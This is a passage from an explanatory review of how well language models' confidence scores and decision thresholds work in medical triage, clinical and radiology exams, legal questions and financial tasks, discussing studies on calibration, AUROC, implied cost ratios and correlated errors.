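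ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the emergencies in the vignettes and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the vignettes and dispute that this happened because the underlying model couldn't recognize an emergency. They asked several models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. The outcome AUROCs were between 0.95 and 0.99, so patients who needed emergency care nearly always got higher probabilities than patients who didn't.

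Doctors wrote the vignettes, and the researchers made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care. The main analysis used 576 versions, including 64 emergencies, so the test apparently covered only four different emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed about 33 of the 64 and raised about 51 false alarms among the other 512.

The main analysis also left out 384 versions in which doctors thought the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure it required an emergency department. When Yamin and colleagues counted these as emergencies and added 288 textbook cases in a second analysis, AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. The higher figures from the main analysis therefore apply to patients doctors found easy to classify.

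### Recovering the cost ratio behind a decision

A model that recommends emergency care for some patients and not others makes a trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary visits, even if nobody has told it how to weigh them. Yamin and colleagues measured this trade-off with two prompts for each patient. In one, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning how bad either mistake would be. In the other, they asked for a yes-or-no decision on going to an emergency department immediately. One patient is a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and now feels fine.

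The researchers then fitted a curve that relates the decisions to the probabilities, and found the probability p at which the model switches from no to yes. If the model is minimizing expected cost, the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary referral is

cost ratio = (1 − p)/p

If a model refers patients whose predicted probability of an emergency is above 0.20, its threshold implies that a missed emergency is 4 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Lowering the threshold to 0.09 raises that ratio to about 10. These ratios come from solving Pauker and Kassirer's treatment rule for the relative harm of the two errors instead of for the threshold.

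A single threshold of this kind generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. The default cost ratios differed widely between models, and between reasoning settings of the same model, although all gave moderate to strong priority to avoiding missed emergencies. A clinic that uses a model without stating its own priorities gets the model's default ratio.

The recovered ratio relates a model's decisions to its own probabilities, so it can misrepresent how those decisions affect patients if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose a model refers patients it scores above 0.20, but half of the patients it scores at 0.20 need emergency care. Its cost ratio appears to be 4, but it actually sends patients home until their real risk reaches 50%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. This limitation is serious here because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

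### How much of the failure was a bad threshold?

Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the under-triage to an implicit preference against referring patients. But they also report that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than could have been caught using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same false-alarm rate. The choice of referral threshold can't explain that shortfall.

A short calculation suggests that this part is large. The service caught 48% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%. A ROC curve through that point can have an area of at most 0.10 × 0.48 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.948, slightly below the lowest AUROC in the comparison. A smooth curve of the usual shape with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 85% of emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. A lower threshold would have caught more emergencies and raised more false alarms, but it could not have put the service on that curve.

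Prompting results fit this reading. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. They report that the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals, and in the second analysis by roughly 30% with a marginal increase. Lowering the threshold for referral normally increases both emergencies caught and unnecessary referrals, so the original decisions were probably worse than those the model could have made by applying a suitable threshold to its probabilities.

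The researchers suggest that the service may not have applied one consistent trade-off. Its hidden instructions or safeguards might also have changed the answers. Outsiders can't check, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and its configuration is not public. GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the service's more closely than the other models' did, so it is a reasonable but inexact stand-in. The reanalysis shows that the model behind the service could probably rank these patients well, but not that a better threshold alone would have made the service safe.

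### Can a prompt set the threshold?

Yamin and colleagues tested seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted. Stating the threshold, such as 0.09, gave similar results to stating the costs.

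Older and smaller models did much worse in a September 2026 study by Liu, Ding and colleagues, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. The study tested two Qwen models and two Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model read eight facts about each of 768 women, such as her age and glucose level, and classified her risk of developing diabetes as high or low. The prompts stated 11 cost ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, in three wordings.

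Probes on the models' activations separated the women who developed diabetes from those who didn't with an AUROC of about 0.83, matching conventional classifiers. The probes could also detect which mistake was described as worse in the prompt. So the activations contained both pieces of information that the decision required.

The outputs mostly failed to account correctly for the stated costs of mistakes. If the cost of a missed case rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, the model should lean further towards "high". If the cost of a false alarm rises in the same way, it should lean further towards "low". In most cases, a larger number shifted the output in the same direction whichever mistake it applied to. Liu and colleagues tested four models with three wordings, and only 2 of the 12 combinations shifted in opposite directions for the two mistakes and also put the ratios in the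 right order.

The two studies are compatible, because the models that ignored costs in the diabetes study gave a one-word answer without reasoning, and the triage study found its weakest responses under similar conditions. A model that can repeat a cost ratio may not apply it, so a clinic should try several ratios and check whether the model's decisions change as they should.

Alternatively, software outside the model can apply the threshold to the model's probability. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold using a modest number of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. As with System B, a well-chosen threshold can make up for poor calibration if the model ranks cases well and the relationship between score and risk stays stable.

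### Thirteen models at the same cut-off

Decision models, a new type of model, return a probability for each given option instead of writing text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 1,273 four-option exam questions from MedQA. The study treated the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence and measured error-detection AUROC.

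The next table also shows the result of releasing every answer with a confidence of at least 0.90. The last column adds up reviews and released errors, counting each error as 10 reviews, as in the invented hospital. Reviewing every answer would give a total of 1,273.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Share released at 0.90 | Error rate among released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 88.3% | 0.901 | 69% | 1.71% | 546 |
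| Decider V1.1 27B | 87.8% | 0.901 | 76% | 3.01% | 600 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 0.895 | 77% | 2.66% | 554 |
| Liquid d1 | 88.4% | 0.892 | 68% | 1.85% | 566 |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2% | 0.865 | 82% | 7.39% | 1,001 |
| Clef | 84.8% | 0.865 | 65% | 3.37% | 721 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 79.6% | 0.825 | 55% | 5.16% | 935 |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 0.811 | 80% | 10.82% | 1,356 |
| Clef Omni | 79.4% | 0.806 | 40% | 5.36% | 1,039 |
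| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 59% | 12.77% | 1,481 |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 16% | 3.02% | 1,134 |
| Drex v1.5 | 73.5% | 0.777 | 55% | 11.48% | 1,376 |
| Clef Flash | 73.7% | 0.766 | 38% | 9.67% | 1,257 |

AUROC was a useful guide here. The four models with the highest AUROCs also had the lowest total costs and the four lowest error rates at the cut-off. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between AUROC and error rate was −0.76.

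AUROC was much less reliable for choosing between particular models. Mercury Decide and Clef have the same AUROC and almost the same accuracy, but Mercury Decide's error rate at the cut-off is more than twice as high. It released 210 more answers than Clef and 49 more errors. Solar Decide has a higher AUROC than Kev 4B and is far more accurate, but a hospital that used it at this cut-off would do worse than one that reviewed every answer.

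A low error rate at the cut-off can also be misleading when a model releases few answers. Kev 4B and Decider both had an error rate of about 3%, but Kev 4B released only 199 answers, compared with 963 for Decider. Kev 4B's error rate was low because it was seldom confident, so using it would save reviewers little work.

Calibration accounts for much of the difference. JEV's released answers had an average confidence of 0.982, and 98.3% were right. Solar Decide's had an average confidence of 0.979, but only 89.2% were right. A hospital might be able to reduce Solar Decide's errors to an acceptable level by using a separate set of labelled answers to choose a higher threshold. Freyer and colleagues did not try this because they wanted to test the probabilities as the models returned them.

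The researchers also tested 15 configurations of ordinary generative models, but did not assess their confidence or repeatability. The most accurate, GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 96.9% of the questions correctly. If the hospital released all of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers without any confidence score, the 40 errors would carry a total penalty of 400, lower than with any of the decision models. A good confidence score therefore doesn't necessarily make up for lower accuracy. But the decision models were much cheaper and faster. JEV cost about 3 cents per 1,000 questions and typically answered in a third of a second, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost 86 cents and took 2.5 seconds.

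### The same question three times

A threshold is hard to defend if the same case can pass on one run and fail on the next. Freyer and colleagues therefore put every question to each decision model three times. Four models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Clef, returned the same answers and probabilities every time. Solar Decide chose the same option in all three runs for only 92.3% of questions, and changed its answer to about 98. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 82.6%, 82.3% and 82.8%, so nobody could have detected the changed answers from an overall score.

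JEV gave the same answer in all three runs for 98.1% of questions, but the probability of its chosen answer was identical for only 45.1%. The average change between two runs was about 0.015, which is enough to move an answer from 0.895 to 0.91, past a threshold of 0.90. How often this happens depends on how many answers have a probability near the threshold, so a hospital should count the decisions that change between runs as well as measure the average change in probability.

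Getting the same answer repeatedly is not evidence that it is correct. Clef Flash returned identical answers and probabilities in every run, and the same 9.7% of its answers above the cut-off were wrong.

### Differences between specialties

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared token probabilities, stated confidence and semantic entropy in ten open models, using 1,810 exam questions from eleven clinical specialties. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten runs per question, gave the best results overall.

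The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest error-detection AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it got only 51% of the questions right but separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of the larger models. Its high AUROC doesn't make it the safest choice, because many of its errors may be easy to detect, and reviewers would still have to deal with all of them.

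The more accurate model was not always better calibrated either. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B got 89% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. The difference in calibration, measured on 145 questions, was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). As with other entropy scores, the calibration figures depend on how the researchers converted entropy to a scale from 0 to 1.

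All ten models did little better than chance on speech-language pathology, with accuracies between 27% and 35%. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 31% of those questions correctly, compared with 93% in clinical psychology. Faulty questions or a faulty answer key might partly explain why all the scores were so low, since the models differ widely in ability elsewhere. Whether or not the test is faulty, a hospital's speech therapists would learn nothing useful from a model's average over all specialties.

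Models were most accurate on questions about definitions and least accurate on questions about procedures. Testoni and Calixto found that confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types of question. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, had the highest accuracy on procedures (71.5%) but the worst calibration and discrimination on them, so a doctor who chose it for its accuracy would get the least help from its confidence scores in finding its mistakes.

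The researchers also tried a form of conformal prediction, with a target of 90% set coverage, on three large models and the six most common specialties.

| Model | Sets containing the right answer | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the target because it rarely returned a second option. Its shortfall over all 870 questions is too large to be due to chance. Results for single specialties are less certain. OpenBioLLM's set coverage of 86.2% in infectious diseases has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the true coverage may be 90% or higher.

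Semantic entropy takes ten runs, which may be too slow for a busy clinic. As an alternative that needs only one run, Testoni and Calixto counted three features of the model's written reasoning: its length, the number of self-directed questions, and the number of times "Wait" appeared. They used labelled answers to turn these counts into a confidence score. For the two reasoning models they tested, the score came close to semantic entropy on both AUROC and calibration. They call this result exploratory, and the score would need new labels for a model with a different writing style.

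### Allowing a model to say it doesn't know

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) tests models on difficult medical images. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues introduced the first version in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* in September 2025. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, from the same laboratory, reported an accuracy of 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

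The second version, RadLE 2.0, also tests confidence. The laboratory has announced a full paper, but the main public account so far is The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases, rating their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answering "I don't know". A correct diagnosis given with high confidence earned full points, an equally confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

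The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, close to the radiologists' accuracy, but it did not have the highest confidence-weighted score among the models. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

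This score reveals confident guesses better than accuracy does, but it gives little reason to report moderate confidence honestly. Suppose a right answer gains as many points as a wrong answer loses, and that number rises with confidence, as the published description suggests. A radiologist who is 60% sure then gains an average of 2 points by staking 10, but only 1 by staking 5. The best strategy is therefore to report the highest confidence whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". In that case, the score is not a proper scoring rule. It also gives equal weight to a confident misdiagnosis and a confident correct diagnosis, which few hospitals would do.

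Adding an "I don't know" option to a multiple-choice question may change a model's answer even when the model doesn't choose that option. *CLEAR*, a 2026 study of noise and ambiguity in medical questions, added one to questions that already had an option for rejecting all the listed answers. *CLEAR* reports that models seldom chose the new option, but that its presence changed how almost every model answered. When GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step, adding the option raised its rate of wrong choices by 7% on MedQA and lowered it by 6% on another medical set, JAMA-CC. Without step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell by 2% on MedQA and rose by 3% on JAMA-CC. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding the option is harmless.

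### When the right answer is not on the list

Exam questions always include the right answer among the options, but a doctor's list of possible diagnoses may not. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence falls when the right answer is missing. VQA stands for visual question answering, and the test used 1,680 multiple-choice questions about eight types of medical image, including CT scans, X-rays and photographs of skin.

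Even when the right answer was among the options, the 12 models got only 34% to 47% of the questions right. Of the eight confidence scores compared, the probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best at detecting errors for 11 of the 12 models, but its AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.72. Error detection and calibration were both worst on the types of image where the models were least accurate.

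MedGemma-27B ranked normal and abnormal chest X-rays well in the study by Wienholt and colleagues, but its error-detection AUROC here was at most 0.56. Its letter probability, the score that worked best for most models, had an ECE of 0.531. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE was above 0.39 with every score.

Fazla and colleagues then replaced the right answer with "None of the options is correct". A model that understood the image should have picked this new option, or at least become less confident. Accuracy fell sharply, but uncertainty barely changed, so they conclude that a threshold on these scores would not catch such errors.

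Answers with higher uncertainty on the original question were more likely to fail once the right option was removed, so uncertainty scores can identify fragile answers in advance. This helps developers test a model, since they have both versions of each question. It is less helpful to a doctor whose list lacked the right diagnosis from the start, because the doctor never sees the version that includes it.

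### What exams and vignettes leave out

An exam question or vignette normally supplies the facts needed to decide. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly or not know that it matters, and the doctor has to work out what to ask. Freyer and colleagues point out that a medical record can leave a decision unresolved, while for their test questions they assume that one option can be chosen. A confidence score that works on complete descriptions may fail in an ordinary consultation, where details can be missing or contradictory.

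Some models may also have seen MedQA's questions and answers during training, because the dataset is public. Memorized answers could make a model look more accurate and better calibrated than it would be with new patients. Freyer and colleagues did not measure how much this affected their results.

The mix of cases also differs. Emergencies made up 11% of the cases in the main triage analysis. If a model caught 95% of emergencies in that test and sent 15% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily, about 44% of the patients it referred would need emergency care. If only 1% of a service's users had an emergency, the figure would be about 6%, with the same AUROC and threshold. The hospital would see roughly 16 unnecessary visits for each real emergency, so it might want a different threshold.

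Doctors decided which patients in the vignettes needed emergency care, but the patients were invented, so nobody could follow them to see who got worse. Some real patients who were told to wait would go to hospital anyway when their symptoms worsened, while others would stay at home because of the advice. The 33 missed emergencies in the triage test therefore don't show how many people would be harmed.

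## What do the tests in law and finance show?

A lawyer or financial analyst may need nearly as long to check a model's reasoning as to do the work themselves. A confidence score would save time if it showed which answers need checking. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a classifier can learn to produce such a score from the reasoning itself. Its benchmark, RMCB, contains 347,496 reasoning traces (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer) from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters.

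### Learning confidence from written reasoning

For each model, the researchers trained small classifiers, called estimators, to predict whether an answer was right. The training questions came from ten datasets with 1,000 questions each, including law exams and questions about financial reports. The 51,951 test questions came from six other datasets, including LegalBench, with 21,167 legal questions, and FinQA, with 1,138 questions about company reports. The test therefore measured how well the estimators worked on unfamiliar kinds of questions, which they would also encounter in a law firm or bank.

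Some estimators used the text of the trace, and others used the model's internal activations or token probabilities at each step. For comparison, the researchers asked each model to rate its own answer on a ten-point scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They left out agreement between repeated answers because generating several long traces for every question would have taken too much computation.

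The next table shows the results averaged over all six models and six test datasets. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that each method classified as wrong.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN, which reads the trace as one text | 0.672 | 0.160 | 29% |
| ETTIN-HGA, which also uses the division into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 | 28% |
| GNN-SB-GCN, which links the activations of successive steps | 0.653 | 0.150 | 43% |
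| PHSV, which uses the activations of the last step | 0.598 | 0.197 | 39% |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 14% |

ETTIN had the best AUROC and ETTIN-HGA the best ECE, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe as a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. But their AUROCs differ by only 0.002, so a firm would lose almost nothing by choosing ETTIN-HGA, the better calibrated one. All the methods had low AUROCs, which matters more than this trade-off.

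One dataset, MedMCQA, may make the averages look worse than they should. The six models got between 23% and 29% of its four-option medical questions right, and guessing would give 25%. The researchers call the dataset exceptionally challenging, but an answer key that didn't match the options would produce the same pattern. For the model QwQ-32B, leaving out MedMCQA raises ETTIN's average AUROC from 0.659 to 0.687 and lowers its average ECE from 0.171 to 0.099.

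### What an AUROC of 0.672 means for a reviewer

Suppose a law firm receives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, with confidence scores that have an AUROC of 0.672. The firm reviews the least confident answers first. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it would have to review these numbers of answers:

| Wrong answers caught | Answers reviewed | Error rate among the rest |
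|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 288 | 7.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 605 | 5.1% |
| 90 of 100 | 758 | 4.1% |
| 95 of 100 | 855 | 3.5% |

With System A, which has an AUROC of 0.883, a reviewer finds 80 of the 100 errors by checking 200 answers. At an AUROC of 0.672, checking 200 answers would find about 39 errors. Checking 200 answers at random would find 20.

If a released error is as bad as 10 reviews, the lowest possible loss for this firm is equivalent to about 780 reviews, compared with 400 for System A and 1,000 for reviewing everything. Using the score would therefore reduce the firm's loss by at most about a fifth compared with full review.

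### Results on legal questions

On LegalBench, the estimators were better at predicting a model's overall accuracy than at finding its errors. The table shows results for three of the six models.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence: AUROC / ECE | ETTIN-HGA: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | 47% | 0.497 / 0.273 | 0.525 / 0.071 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% | 0.506 / 0.168 | 0.615 / 0.101 |
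| QwQ-32B | 64% | 0.612 / 0.177 | 0.593 / 0.095 |

ETTIN-HGA had a much lower ECE than stated confidence did for all three models, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.615. Another estimator had an ECE of 0.020 and an AUROC of 0.555 on Phi's answers. Like the invented System D, this estimator had roughly the right average confidence but was little help in choosing which answers to check.

Stated confidence ranked QwQ-32B's answers better than ETTIN-HGA did. It did better still for EXAONE-Deep-32B, with an AUROC of 0.688, while several trained estimators ranked that model's answers worse than chance, one with an AUROC of 0.397. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that asking models for their confidence is unreliable. The averages are consistent with this, but a firm using EXAONE-Deep-32B for legal work would have had good reason to try stated confidence.

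The choice of training questions may explain some of the weak results. The legal training questions came from Swiss law exams, while LegalBench consists largely of tasks on American law, many of them short classifications. An estimator that had learned to detect sound reasoning in exam answers might not detect it in a decision about a contract clause.

An earlier study, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), asked GPT-4 and other models specific questions about US federal court cases and checked the answers against court records. The models gave false answers at least 58% of the time and were poor at predicting when they would do so. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

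*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) then tested commercial legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. These error rates don't show whether a confidence score could have identified the bad answers. There is little evidence on that question, and LegalBench is a poor substitute because its questions don't require the model to search for the law.

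### What makes a legal answer right?

A legal answer can be right in one place and wrong in another, whereas a medical fact such as a drug's effect on blood pressure is broadly the same everywhere. For example, the usual time limit for suing over a broken contract is six years in England and five in Scotland. If a model always answers "six years" with a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of its users are asking about England and the rest about Scotland, it is perfectly calibrated on average, even though everyone asking about Scotland gets a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9.

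Changes in the law cause the same problem. A new statute or a higher court's ruling can make a correct answer wrong, and the model will keep giving it with the same confidence until someone updates the model or the documents it searches. The answer key in a test set may be out of date for the same reason.

Some legal questions have no settled answer. Suppose 60% of judges would read an insurance clause as covering a flood and 40% would not. A model that gives "covered" a probability of 0.6 has described the law well, but an answer key with a single correct option can't show this, and if that option is "not covered", the model's answer counts as an error. A better test would compare the 0.6 with the share of judges or experienced lawyers who chose "covered", although collecting those opinions would be expensive.

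A lawyer doesn't need a confidence score to check that a cited case exists, because it can be looked up in a court database, and a firm can require this for every citation. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer, because the lawyer has to read it. A confidence score would be most useful for judging arguments, but those answers are also the hardest to label as right or wrong, so tests provide the least evidence about how well the score works for them.

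### Model size and selective risk

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, found that errors in law were much easier to screen out with a larger model. They trained three sizes of decision model, the type that Freyer and colleagues tested in medicine. The training set contained 13 million Chinese-language decisions, but only 24,000 were about law and 24,000 about finance. The test consisted of 4,300 legal and 3,600 financial decisions.

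AURC, in the next table, is the average error rate among released answers across all levels of coverage.

| Parameters | Law: accuracy | Law: ECE | Law: AURC | Finance: accuracy | Finance: ECE | Finance: AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 67.8% | 0.0405 | 0.133 | 74.0% | 0.0245 | 0.093 |
| 2 billion | 68.7% | 0.0337 | 0.138 | 76.5% | 0.0213 | 0.086 |
| 4 billion | 77.2% | 0.0202 | 0.076 | 83.6% | 0.0165 | 0.043 |

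AURC in law fell by almost half between the two larger models, partly because accuracy rose. With a perfect ranking, AURC would still have been 0.055 for the 2-billion model and 0.028 for the 4-billion model. The excess over this minimum fell from 0.083 to 0.048, so the larger model also ranked its answers better. A firm comparing the two models by ECE could have missed the improvement, because the difference in legal ECE was within the range of chance.

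The larger model wasn't always better. In law, the 2-billion-parameter model was no better than the 0.8-billion-parameter model at ranking its answers, and its small lead in accuracy may be due to chance. The researchers trained each model only once, so another training run might give different results.

The largest model got 364 more legal questions right than the 2-billion-parameter model. About 334 of that net gain came from 1,498 questions about applying explicit legal rules, where accuracy rose from 53% to 76%. This is good evidence that size helps with applying a stated rule, but weak evidence that it would help with legal research or argument.

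Training also made a difference between models of the same size. Yan and Guo trained another 4-billion-parameter model on the same decisions plus examples of finding names and other details in text. It got 82.4% of the legal questions right, with an ECE of 0.0169.

Each of the 4,300 legal questions has one correct option. The test also includes 3,078 questions whose correct answer is a spread of probabilities over several options, but none are about law. The test therefore can't show whether a model recognizes that a legal question is unsettled.

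### Questions about financial documents

Answering a FinQA question means calculating a figure from the text and tables in a company's report, such as the percentage change in a cost from one year to the next. Analysts can check the answer by repeating the calculation. The RMCB results for three models show that stated confidence was little help in deciding which calculations to repeat.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence: AUROC / ECE | ETTIN: AUROC / ECE |
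|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.500 / 0.403 | 0.650 / 0.236 |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 0.560 / 0.487 | 0.642 / 0.218 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 34% | 0.577 / 0.400 | 0.696 / 0.203 |

QwQ-32B was right 37% of the time. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence was about 0.85. ETTIN reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, but its ECE was still above 0.2 for all three models. ETTIN was trained on easier questions, and one of the models answered 80% of the questions in the training datasets correctly. An estimator trained mostly on correct answers will tend to overestimate how often answers are correct.

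A bank would have reason to check the labels marking answers right or wrong before relying on these results. Four models with 8 to 33 billion parameters got between 34% and 37% of the FinQA questions right, although their accuracy on a maths dataset ranged from 84% to 94%. The FinQA scores may be so similar because the grader rejected correct figures over rounding, or because the questions lacked information. A fifth model, Magistral-Small, got only 3% of the FinQA questions and 4% of the maths questions right, possibly because a length limit of 4,096 tokens cut off its answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to grade open-ended answers, and they list the lack of expert human labels as a limitation.

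The Chinese decision models had far lower ECEs in finance, but recalibrating a model on questions from mixed subjects can worsen its calibration there. Yan and Guo fitted one temperature for each model to labelled decisions from all subjects. For the smallest model, this lowered overall ECE from 0.0107 to 0.0028 but raised ECE in finance from 0.0150 to 0.0306.

The cause was a difference between subjects. Before the change, the model's average confidence on general questions was 3 percentage points above its accuracy. Lowering confidence on all questions reduced that gap but left confidence on financial questions 2 points below accuracy. When the results were combined, the remaining overconfidence on general questions partly cancelled the underconfidence on financial ones. A bank that uses such a model only for financial decisions should fit the temperature to those decisions.

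### Credit and fraud

In credit scoring and fraud detection, the model predicts something about a customer or a payment, so the relevant ranking measure is outcome AUROC. The tests on financial documents measured error-detection AUROC instead.

ECE can be misleading for rare events such as fraud because a small gap in probability can be a large relative error. Suppose a bank pays $5 to review a payment, and a review always catches fraud. If a model gives a group of payments a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should review those above $2,500, since 0.2% of $2,500 is $5. If the real chance is 0.4%, the threshold should be $1,250. The gap between confidence and observed frequency is only 0.002, which would look excellent as an ECE, but the bank's expected fraud losses on these payments are twice its estimate.

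A bank should therefore compare the predicted number of frauds with the actual number, and the predicted losses with the actual losses. It should do this separately for small and large payments, since most payments may be small while most of the money at risk is in a few large ones.

Neither RMCB nor Yan and Guo's main results for the Chinese decision models answer these questions, because RMCB's financial test consists of questions about documents and Yan and Guo's results combine all financial decisions. A good score on either test is not evidence that a language model's probability of default or fraud is accurate enough to price a loan or block a payment.

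### Financial forecasts

Market forecasts have clear labels, because a share price either rises or doesn't, but collecting enough independent labels takes a long time. Suppose a model gives each of 500 companies a 60% chance that its share price will rise next quarter. In half of all quarters 90% of the shares rise, and in the other half 30% do. Over many quarters, 60% of the shares rise, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But its ECE is 0.30 in every quarter, because accuracy is always 30 percentage points above or below the forecast of 60%.

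One event, such as a change in interest rates, affects most of the companies, so the 500 forecasts are not 500 separate tests. Ten years of forecasts would cover only 40 quarters. Testing a language model on past quarters that may be covered in its training data doesn't solve this, because the model could be reproducing the outcome rather than forecasting it. A sound test has to use events that happened after the training data ends, which leaves few quarters.

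Neither benchmark measures the calibration of forecasts like these. Their results on documents and listed options can't replace such a test, because a model could calculate correctly from a report and still be overconfident in its forecasts for next quarter.

### When many answers fail together

A bank may use one model for thousands of similar decisions, and it bears all the losses. Average calibration shows how many errors to expect over time, but the bank also needs to know how many could happen at once.

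Suppose Systems E and F each read 10,000 loan documents a month and report a confidence of 0.98 for every answer. Over the long run, 2% of each system's answers are wrong, so both have an ECE of 0. System E's errors are independent of one another. System F usually gets 1% of its answers wrong, but in one month out of 20, a lender introduces a new form that the system misreads, and its error rate rises to 21%.

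| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Long-run error rate | 2% | 2% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Errors in a typical month | about 200 | about 100 |
| Errors in the worst month out of 20 | about 223 | about 2,100 |

If each error costs $1,000, the average loss is $200,000 a month with either system. A bank that sets aside $500,000 a month is safe with System E, but System F's bad months cost $2.1 million, and the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. AUROC, the Brier score and log loss don't show the difference either, because none of them accounts for which errors happen together.

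The size of the swings depends on the correlation between errors. If n answers each have a probability p of being wrong, and any two in the same month have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

variance = n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 14 errors for System E, where ρ is 0, and 436 errors for System F, where ρ is about 0.10. A small correlation has such a large effect because the formula multiplies it by almost 10,000.

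A test on one month's documents would probably miss the problem. The month has a 95% chance of being an ordinary one, in which System F gets 99% of the answers right and looks better than System E. The test set should therefore cover many months, lenders and types of form, even if that means fewer documents from each.

A confidence threshold can't protect the bank from System F, because the wrong answers have the same confidence as the right ones, but checking a sample of answers early in the month can. If staff check a random 100 of the first 1,000 answers and stop the system when at least 5 are wrong, the probability of a false alarm in an ordinary month is about 0.3%. In a bad month, the check would almost certainly stop the system after about 210 errors instead of 2,100, provided the new form is in use from the start.

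Yan and Guo found a similar failure on their 3,151 general questions about a product catalogue. Between two points in the training of the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on these questions fell from 75% to 30%, or about 1,400 more errors. Accuracy on all general questions fell only from 72.6% to 71.9%, because the model improved on other questions. The finished 4-billion-parameter model still had an ECE of 0.226 on the catalogue questions, compared with 0.029 on all general questions.

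Test results are also less certain when questions are correlated. Many of the general questions came from the same records, so a model that misread one record could get several questions wrong. The researchers found that this made the standard error of accuracy more than four times as large as it would be for independent questions, so the 96,922 questions provided about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. In law, where few questions shared a record, the standard error grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4.

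A second model is a weak safeguard if it makes the same mistakes. The 2-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models gave the same answer to 76% of the legal questions. A firm that released only those answers would still have an error rate of 17%, compared with 23% if it released all of the larger model's answers. The smaller model gave the same wrong answer in 560 of the larger model's 980 legal errors. The two models came from the same family and had the same training data, so a model from another developer might catch more errors. A firm would still have to measure how often both models give the same wrong answer before counting their agreement as a check.

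## What do people do with the confidence they are shown?

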